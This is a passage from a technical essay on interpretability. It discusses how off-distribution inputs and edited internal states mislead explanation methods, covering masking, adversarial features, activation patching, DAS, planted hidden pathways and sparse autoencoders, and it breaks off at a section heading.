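On the data used for fitting, the average corrected probabilities match the original label frequencies by construction. The KL measure is computed from counts of top labels, not average probabilities, so it needn't reach zero, but we should expect it to improve a lot. With a correction for each blanking rate, the match holds at each rate separately, while nothing forces a single retrained model to match at every rate. Sridhar and colleagues conclude from the low divergences that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the model's outputs. Accuracy is better evidence for this conclusion because it depends on individual predictions.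 They report that both versions of MCal raised accuracy on blanked inputs, although the draft describes the accuracy as improved or competitive.

The evidence that the explanations themselves improved is weaker. On the brain scans, the patches that LIME and SHAP ranked highest had better sufficiency scores after the correction. But MCal trains the model to give a partly blank scan the same label as the complete one, so sufficiency should improve even for patches chosen at random. A comparison with random rankings would have shown how much of the improvement came from better explanations. Sridhar and colleagues also report that removing the top-ranked patches lowered the model's confidence less than before, and count this as robustness. Hase and colleagues call the same quantity comprehensiveness, and treat a lower value as a sign of a worse explanation.

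In a small case study, Sridhar and colleagues applied MCal to GPT-4o-mini, a language model whose weights OpenAI hasn't released. The model had to choose between four drugs in a medical exam question. After the correction, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria", blood in the urine, which they call a hallmark of poisoning by one of the drugs, and less to "suprapubic", which only describes where the pain was. The model could still have relied on "suprapubic", even though a doctor may find the new ranking more sensible. Sridhar and colleagues ask for review by medical experts and further tests of faithfulness.

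## Whether artifacts are part of what the model has learned

A word ranking that looks wrong to a doctor can still describe a model accurately. Fong and Vedaldi concede something similar about artifacts, which they say "explain part of the network behavior". An explanation that looks like nonsense may therefore be wrong, or it may correctly describe a model that relies on meaningless patterns.

A model might respond to a pattern that means nothing to people for two reasons. The pattern may affect the model only because the changed input is off-distribution, in which case it is an artifact, and an explanation built on it is misleading about normal use. Or the pattern may occur in natural inputs and correlate with a particular label, in which case the model learned it like any other pattern. I'll call this an unintuitive regularity. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation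 reveals image classification model pathologies*, mention a skin cancer classifier that did well on test data but relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had added when they already suspected cancer. An explanation that highlights the ruler looks odd but is correct, and a hospital would want to see it.

### Questions cut down to one word

Explanations of text models usually highlight the most important words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) instead removed the least important words and looked at what was left. They defined a word's importance as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is removed, and estimated it from the gradient. They deleted a word with low importance and repeated the process for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They followed several deletion orders at once to find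 the shortest possible text.

They shortened inputs for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), answering questions about a picture (VQA), and judging how a second sentence relates to a first (SNLI). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving an average of 2.27 words on SQuAD, 2.30 on VQA and 1.50 on SNLI. The models' confidence hardly fell on SQuAD and SNLI, and it rose on VQA. For example, when the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

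People did much worse with the shortened questions than with the full ones. Their score fell from 80.6 to 31.7 on SQuAD, and their accuracy fell from 76.1% to 40.6% on VQA. When they had to choose between the shortened text and the same number of randomly selected words, they showed little preference.

In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, and the paragraph gives the practice grounds of both teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed because the model's confidence barely depended on it. A heat map of the full question would therefore leave "Broncos" unmarked, which looks like a bad explanation. Feng and colleagues call this "not a failure of the interpretation method but of the model itself".

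They mainly blame overconfidence, since nothing in training had taught the models to be unsure about meaningless text. To correct this, they trained the models further to spread their predictions evenly over the possible answers when given the shortened texts. The texts left after deletion then grew to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.87 on VQA and 2.20 on SNLI, and people found them easier to answer on most of the tests. Training on randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect. Accuracy on complete inputs changed by less than one percentage point. The models evidently didn't need their confident responses to fragments to do well on normal inputs, as one would expect if those responses were artifacts.

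However, when Feng and colleagues gave 150 shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction as the original model 81.3% of the time. Even with only three labels, a quirk of one model wouldn't usually transfer this often. SNLI is also known to contain clues that let a model predict the label from the second sentence alone, so some of the leftover words may be informative. In one case, the leftover word was "dancing" and the label was "contradiction". One could count how often the two occur together in unshortened sentence pairs, but the study doesn't report this.

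### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for the smallest sets of pixels that are enough for a confident prediction. Such a set $S$ satisfies $f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$, where $x_S$ is the picture with all other pixels replaced by the dataset mean and $\tau$ is a chosen confidence threshold. To find it, they masked pixels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the confidence least, until none were left. The pixels masked last are the most important.

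On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, three networks needed less than 3% of the pixels on average to be 99% confident. When Carter and colleagues kept only the last 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024, a ResNet18 labelled 94.76% of the pictures correctly, compared with 95.17% for complete pictures. Four people shown such fragments got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In the larger ImageNet photographs, the sufficient pixels were often outside the object. For a pizza they followed the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

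A picture with 95% of its pixels blanked out is off-distribution, so these results could be artifacts. To check, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on the 5% fragments of the training pictures and tested them on fragments of held-out pictures. A ResNet18 reached 94.96% accuracy when trained on these fragments, compared with 51.27% when trained on randomly chosen pixels. They conclude that the fragments contain real statistical signals that carry over to new pictures.

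This test has a flaw, because a network that had seen the complete held-out picture chose which pixels to keep. It chose them to preserve its own prediction, so the choice itself can give away the label. Suppose it kept the top left corner of every cat picture and the top right corner of every dog picture. A new network could then tell cats from dogs perfectly by position, even if the corners contained nothing but wall. The accuracies suggest that something like this happened:

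| Network that chose the pixels | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| None (complete pictures) | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

*Test accuracy on CIFAR-10, from Carter and colleagues. Each column is a type of network trained and tested on the pixels that the network in the row chose.*

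The accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels rather than which network learned from them. ResNet20 did better with 5% of the pixels, chosen by ResNet18, than with complete pictures. A fragment can't contain more evidence than the whole picture, so the choice of pixels must have passed on some of what ResNet18 had learned. Carter and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the signals don't depend on a particular model. But a second ResNet18, trained on complete pictures from different starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's fragments correctly.

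The results with random pixels don't have this problem, because no network chose them. On ImageNet, a network trained on a random 10% of the pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for chosen pixels and 77.2% for complete pictures. Random pixels therefore carry information about the label, but it isn't clear that people would find them meaningless. A tenth of each picture is nearly 9,000 pixels, which may well show the outline of an object. The test with people covered only chosen pixels from CIFAR-10.

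### Invisible patterns that predict real labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran a cleaner test, because they left the test pictures alone:

1. Take a training picture, say of a cat, and pick another class, say "dog".
2. Alter the picture very slightly, until an ordinary network labels it "dog". This is an adversarial example.
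3. Store the altered picture with the label "dog", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures.
5. Test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues picked the wrong classes at random, a network trained on the set labelled 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. In a second version, they gave each class a fixed wrong label, such as "dog" for every cat. A network that learned what cats look like from this set would label every cat in the test "dog". The trained network still got 43.7% of the test pictures right, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% with random wrong labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

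In the second version, only the faint alterations linked the training pictures to the right answers. The same faint patterns must therefore occur in ordinary pictures of dogs and help to predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to each picture. It is useful but non-robust if

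$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,\phi(x + \delta)\Bigr] < 0,$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of alterations an attacker may make. For example, suppose $y\,\phi(x)$ averages 0.1 on ordinary pictures, and an invisible alteration can lower it by 0.3. The feature then helps with ordinary pictures, but under attack the average is $-0.2$ and the feature points to the wrong class.

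An adversarial example can therefore be off-distribution even though it contains a pattern that occurs in natural images. The faint dog pattern added to a cat image, for example, occurs in images of dogs but practically never in images of cats. When the network classifies the altered cat as a dog, it uses the pattern as it does on ordinary images. The swirls that made GoogLeNet fail to recognise an espresso might be another such pattern. Fong and Vedaldi didn't test whether similar swirls help the network to recognise other things.

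### What later studies confirmed and revised

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial examples may also have other causes. Preetum Nakkiran had built some that fooled one network but not others, and a new network trained on them couldn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. With ordinary adversarial examples, the new networks reached 62.0% accuracy for random labels and 33.4% for fixed ones, broadly in line with the original study. With examples designed not to fool other networks, which Crawford and colleagues call "adversarial bugs", they reached 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing.

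Simply attacking a network produces both kinds of adversarial example. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels, about 40% of the successful examples hardly affected networks trained from other starting weights. With a limit of 8 levels, almost all of the successful examples affected those networks. A mask that needs only tiny changes may therefore be more likely to exploit a bug than one that makes large changes, though the experiments didn't involve masks.

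Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, accept that non-robust features predict labels, but doubt that they are "real". They trained networks on pictures that contained only such features, using ordinary training and three methods that learn without labels. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned, relative to a network trained on natural pictures. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This is a fair limit on how general the features are, but it matters less when explaining a classifier trained in that way. The comparison may also have favoured ordinary training, because the features came from a classifier trained that way.

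Researchers still don't agree on what happens inside the networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) suggests that a major cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed how easy the models were to attack. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained an artificial model to resist attacks, and it dropped exactly the 70 features out of 100 that he had designated as non-robust. But he had also made those features 30 times weaker than the rest, so the result provides little evidence about real images.

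The patterns people find meaningless can also change. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people guessed how a computer would label adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of them, so people can see something in at least some of these patterns when they know what to look for.

### Why a smoother explanation can hide a fault

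Feature visualisation shows most simply what smoothing does. It produces a picture of what a neuron, or some other unit of a network, responds to. One usually starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the unit's activation $a(x)$. Without further restrictions, the result tends to look like fine-grained noise, so researchers add a regulariser $R$ that penalises unnatural pictures:

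$$\max_x \; a(x) - \lambda R(x).$$

Common ways to limit artifacts are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, to require that the picture still has the same effect on the model after small random shifts, or to allow only pictures that a generative model can produce. Fong and Vedaldi apply the first two to masks, using a total-variation penalty and jitter.

To see the effect of the first, take a unit that computes a weighted sum $\langle w, x \rangle$ of the pixels in a closed ring, and find the picture that maximises

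$$\langle w, x \rangle - \tfrac12 \lVert x \rVert^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} \sum_u (x_u - x_{u+1})^2.$$

The middle term keeps the pixel values finite. If the weights are the same everywhere, neighbouring pixels don't differ and the solution is $x = w$. If the weights alternate between $+1$ and $-1$, setting the derivative to zero gives $w_u - x_u - 4\lambda x_u = 0$, so

$$x = \frac{w}{1 + 4\lambda}.$$

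With $\lambda = 10$, the stripes shrink to 1/41 of their strength and practically vanish. The solution depends only on $w$, so the stripes shrink by the same amount whether the unit learned them because they predict a label or they are left over from its random starting weights.

Coarse masks have a similar effect on attribution. Blurring a dog's face also removes any faint pattern in the same place. If the score drops, the map highlights the face and looks sensible, although the network may have relied mostly on the pattern. A user would then trust the network for the wrong reason and wouldn't expect it to classify a slightly altered cat as a dog. Coarse masks can still reveal larger unintuitive regularities, such as the spoon that mattered more than the chocolate sauce. Fong and Vedaldi present finding such misleading correlations as a strength of their method.

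Restricting the changes to natural images doesn't solve this either. A generator that matched $p(x)$ perfectly would draw dogs with the faint dog pattern, but it would almost never draw one without the other. An explanation based on its pictures therefore couldn't show which of the two the network uses, just as real files couldn't show which of two identical entries the lender's model used. Real generators may also leave the pattern out.

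Jitter may be more selective. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to their adversarial examples. Of the ordinary examples, 95.1% kept their false label, compared with 3.9% of those designed to fool only one network, 85.7% of which returned to their original label. This suggests that averaging over small random changes removes many bugs but keeps most learned patterns. However, the network had seen the same kinds of changes in training, and Fong and Vedaldi's jitter consisted only of small shifts.

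Ilyas and colleagues criticise explanation methods that impose human expectations, including feature visualisation, because these methods hide features that the model uses. They argue that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the model relies on such features, so one has to change how the model is trained. Carter and colleagues likewise warn that explanations biased towards what people expect can make a faulty model look sound. Smoothing away a pattern gives a better description of normal use if the pattern is a bug, but one first has to find out whether it is a bug or a feature the model relies on.

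### Checking the pattern on untouched data

Researchers can tell the two cases apart by testing whether the pattern predicts labels on unaltered held-out data. If it does, it is a regularity in the data, however strange it looks. If it doesn't, the model's response to it is probably an artifact.

If one can describe a pattern, counting is enough to test it. To check the spoon, one would compare how often held-out pictures with and without a spoon have the label "chocolate sauce". If nobody can describe the pattern, one can train a new network on it, as Ilyas and colleagues did. The test pictures must then be complete and unaltered, because otherwise they may contain information about the original model's predictions, as the 5% fragments probably did. Carter and colleagues could have avoided this by choosing the pixel positions in advance, for example by keeping the same border strip of every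 picture.

A negative result is less conclusive than a positive one, because the new network may have failed to learn a pattern that is in the data. But a positive result doesn't prove that the original model uses the pattern. Spoons could predict chocolate sauce in the data even if GoogLeNet didn't use them, so Fong and Vedaldi also had to blur the spoon and check how the score changed.

Held-out data usually come from the same source as the training data, so they share its peculiarities. The rulers would pass this test, because they predict cancer in any photograph from a clinic where doctors measure only suspicious moles. The classifier's failure would show up only in photographs from a clinic that measures every mole or none.

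## When unnatural internal states mislead

Researchers with access to a network's internals often edit its internal state, the numbers (activations) that each layer passes to the next, instead of its input. The layers after the edit compute a function of the edited state, but they were trained only on states that real inputs produce. An unnatural state can therefore trigger an artifact in these layers, just as black squares on a photograph can trigger one in the whole network.

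### Three ways to edit an internal state

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from that run and substitute them for the component's own activations when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling locations.

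A component can have thousands of activations, and the information of interest may occupy a single direction among them. One can therefore limit the patch to that direction. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two states and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

$$h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v.$$

It has A's value along $v$ and B's values in every perpendicular direction.

Mean-difference patching tests whether adding the difference between two classes' average internal states to a state from one class changes the output to the other class. It doesn't require a second run for each edit.

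Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. The researcher proposes a variable that the network might use, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and works out what the output should be if that variable had a different value. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions so that swapping them produces this output as often as possible. The success rate is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Like the search for a mask in Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game, DAS optimizes for the desired output, and its basic objective does not require the edited states to be natural.

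### How mixtures leave the natural region

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows how easily a patch can produce an unnatural state. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. The states $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$ are both on the edge of the disc. If we patch the second activation of $c + (0, r)$ into $c + (r, 0)$, we get $c + (r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc.

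If the states cover the disc evenly, only about 9% of random mixtures fall outside it. But Grant and colleagues prove that some mixtures will fall outside any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, so trying enough pairs will produce an off-distribution state. Marginal removal has the same problem with input features.

Grant and colleagues then measured how far edited states diverged from natural ones for three methods: mean-difference patching, a variant called Boundless DAS that also learns how many directions to swap, and sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a state from a few learned features. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the edited states were further from the natural states than natural states were from each other. They add that this alone doesn't make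 the methods invalid.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some divergence can't affect the output. If the next layer multiplies the state $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the edit adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.$$

The rest of the network receives the same input as it would without $v$. Divergence can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of an activation. Changing that activation from 2 to 5 may create a combination of activations that no real input produces, but the output stays the same.

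Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive for natural states but affects the output after the edit. The edit may then produce the output the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a small network. Four activations feed into three units:

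$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$

$$u_2 = \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),$$

$$u_3 = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ and the average B state is $(0, 0, 1, 0.5)$, so mean-difference patching adds $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$ to each B state.

| State | Activations | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
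|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | $(0, 1, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patched B, case 1 | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Patched B, case 2 | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of A | $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

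*The example network of Grant and colleagues, with the average A state added.*

Both patched states count as A, so the patch appears to work. In case 1, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. Grant and colleagues conclude that the patch changes the label only by activating a hidden pathway, but this is true only in case 1. In case 2, $u_3$ stays at zero and the score comes from $u_1$, which is also active for a natural A state. The three units have exactly the same values as for A in case 1, so any later layer would receive a natural state.

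As a further check, Grant and colleagues project the patched states onto the convex hull of class A, which contains the natural A states and everything between them. Here it is the line segment between the two A states. The nearest point to both patched states is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, where the score is zero, so both label changes disappear. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence caused the change. But a point between natural states need not be natural itself. This one is the average of class A, and it is the only point on the segment that the network doesn't label A. The projection would therefore have removed the change in case 2 as well, even though that change uses an ordinary unit.

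A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed because it has no effect in the situations a researcher tests. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context value $v$ from elsewhere in the network. For the patched state in case 1, the scores for A, B and C are 0.25, 0.25 and $v - 0.5$, and ties go to A. The network therefore outputs A when $v$ is at most 0.75 and C when it is higher. For natural states, it never outputs C unless $v$ exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only with $v = 0$ would see the expected A and miss the change. Similarly, evening out the attention in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues' bracket models had little effect on familiar strings but changed behaviour on unfamiliar ones. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

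### Training edits to stay close to natural states

Their proposed remedy is to add a penalty to DAS. For each edited state $\hat{h}$, one collects natural states in which the variables have the values that the edit is meant to produce, and averages them to get a target $h^*$. The penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, is

$$\tfrac12 \lVert \hat{h} - h^* \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat{h}, h^*).$$

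The first term penalises distance between the edited state and the target, and the second penalises differences in their direction. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the accuracy of Boundless DAS.

Grant and colleagues also trained a small network on artificial states from ten classes, and compared DAS with a version that used only the penalty, limited to the directions that matter for the output. The penalty reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99% for both versions. When they learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another, the penalty gave higher accuracy than ordinary DAS. Lower divergence in training was associated with higher accuracy on the new classes ($R^2 = 0.73$). This is a correlation in a very simple setting, but it connects Fong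 and Vedaldi's two remedies, since the more natural edits also generalised better.

The penalty has the same weakness as the projection, because its target is an average of natural states. In the example network, it would pull edited states towards $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which isn't labelled A. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee removing hidden pathways, and that their penalty doesn't distinguish pernicious from harmless divergence.

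### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

Makelov and colleagues had already described one way in which a patch can activate a hidden pathway. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the input $x$ into three activations, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes the output as

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first activation varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third both varies with the input and affects the output.

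Patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third activation, gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly as if the patch had replaced the signal. This happens because the disconnected activation differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant one. Patching either of them separately would have left the output at 1. No real input produces $(3, 2, 1)$, because the second activation is never 2.

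Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model continues with "Mary". Earlier research had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the fully connected part of layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for this position in that very part of the network, and measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one:

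| What they patched | Reduction | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All activations of the fully connected layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction that DAS found there | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

*Results from Makelov and colleagues. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.*

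Replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer, but replacing one direction within it weakened that answer considerably. Most of this effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output. They call this an interpretability illusion and expect it to be common. The layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect the output.

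Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include inventors of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the effect as a fact about how networks represent information, and they argue that the test used by Makelov and colleagues also rules out good directions. In the copying network, the third activation is the direction $(0, 0, 1)$, which splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that a patch along the remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect.

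However, the loss comes entirely from the remainder being shorter than 1, when the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the remainder rescaled, the patched state is $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so no effect is lost. Wu and colleagues remark that rescaling would make the problem worse, but here rescaling removes it. The test still isn't useful in the copying network, because the misleading direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ has a remainder that points the same way, so it passes too. A network with a single output has only one direction left once the disconnected part is removed, and patching along it always replaces the whole output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's layer, which has 768 outputs.

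Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They interpret a change in 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, since the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right and their own studies reach about 85%. They point out that the reduction in preference can be large even when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the reduction is about 50%. But GPT-2 started from average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and a 46.7% reduction would leave about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects this large would be enough to change the answer.

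Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a further experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained directions to replace one recalled fact with another, using a single pair of facts each time. Wu and colleagues expect a direction trained on one pair to overfit, and want researchers to train on many examples and test on others. When they repeated the experiment with names, they found the same pattern as Makelov and colleagues. Intervening in the residual stream changed 70% of answers, while intervening in the fully connected layer changed 4%.

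The two sides therefore largely agree on where GPT-2 represents the position of the name, but disagree about whether a direction elsewhere in the model that affects the output is misleading or simply a weak result. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) later published a conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Atticus Geiger, who had also co-written the reply. The abstract of this version attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to editing subspaces.

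### Planting hidden pathways to test detectors

The argument was hard to settle because nobody knew which patches in a real model worked for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each added unit computes

$$a(x) = \max(0,\; u \cdot z(x) - b),$$

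where $z(x)$ is the state at a later layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u \cdot z(x)$ on any of their test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, but it can fire when a patch pushes the state further along $u$ than usual. Some of the units push towards the answer that a researcher would expect.

The tasks were to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". For each successful patch, Liu and Chen switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the patch had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

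They then tested whether detectors could find these patches without information about the pathways. The obvious detector measures how far the patched state is from the nearest natural one. Their own, called Hidden-Pathway Contribution, forces each unit in later layers back into its range in natural runs that give the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the small network of Grant and colleagues, this would set $u_3$ to zero and undo the label change in case 1, but it would not change case 2 because $u_1$ is already within its natural range.

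| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural state | Forcing units into range | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silent units | 0.21–0.61 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Extra input to one existing unit | 0.25–0.60 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Extra input to 64 units | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| Extra input to 128 units, each within its natural range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

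*Lowest and highest detection scores (AUROC) over four models and two tasks, from Liu and Chen. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones.*

Distance from natural states was useless as a warning and often misleading. On the pronoun task, successes through planted pathways were closer to natural states than genuine successes in every model. Liu and Chen suggest this is because the pathways let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the answer, while genuine successes often need a larger one. The reversal depends partly on how strong they made the pathways and how far they scaled up some of the edits, so it may not hold for pathways that arise in training.

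The high scores in the first row are expected, because forcing a silent unit into its natural range switches it off, which is almost how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. The last row is a stronger test because every unit looks normal and only the combination is unnatural. No detector worked reliably on every model and task in that row.

DAS tended to find the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when DAS could use any of the first three kinds, 81–100% of its successes got most of their effect from these pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, where the natural signal is stronger, that share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 17–76% in the larger models. Penalising unnatural activity in GPT-2's later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. A high interchange intervention accuracy is therefore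 weak evidence about the natural mechanism unless one also checks the later layers for unnatural activity.

None of this shows how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. When Liu and Chen applied their detector to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches, including those found by DAS, depended heavily on units outside their natural range. They also barred DAS from using its original direction and the directions in which the states vary most. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, this restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times with one main direction excluded. None of these successes relied on pushing units out of range. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that real information can be spread over many directions.

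In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of the 154 successes of the restricted search on the "is" or "are" task depended on such units. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because they can't switch off a pathway they didn't plant. The detector could also have missed many cases. At the threshold used for the unmodified models, it caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes through the first three kinds of planted pathway but at most 2.6% of those through the fourth.

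### When the explainer meets unfamiliar text

A sparse autoencoder can give a misleading account of an internal state even when nobody has edited that state. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained several on states of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model by Anthropic. An autoencoder first turns a state $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state as

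$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is a learned direction for feature $i$. The collection of these directions is called a dictionary. People can label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. But Templeton and colleagues say that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features capture what the model computes.

The autoencoder's dictionary fits the texts used to train it. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, show that other texts, such as financial filings, shift a model's activity into directions that the dictionary covers less well. Suppose all of the activity lies along one line, which the dictionary covers exactly. If new texts rotate the activity by an angle $\theta$, the dictionary misses a share $\sin^2\theta$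 of its squared magnitude, or 25% at 30 degrees. The new texts may be normal inputs for the model even though they differ from those used to train the autoencoder.

Lim and colleagues repair the dictionary without retraining. They rotate it towards the directions active on about 2,000 samples from the new texts, then refit it to those samples. They tested this on transcoders for GPT-2, which are similar to autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input, using prompts that tend to provoke false statements. If the explanation is faithful, removing the 32 strongest features should greatly weaken the model's prediction. The repair raised the score for this effect from 0.737 to 0.963. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score for an autoencoder barely changed, from 0.7892 to 0.7936.

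The refitting step produced the improvement; bringing the dictionary closer to the new activity wasn't enough by itself. Rotation alone reduced the mismatch between the two sets of directions from 7.63 to 0, but it also lowered the score on GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.44. Lim and colleagues also warn that a feature may mean something different afterwards, because its direction has changed even though the same texts activate it. Their score also relies on removing features, which can itself create unnatural states.

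### Why distance doesn't settle the matter

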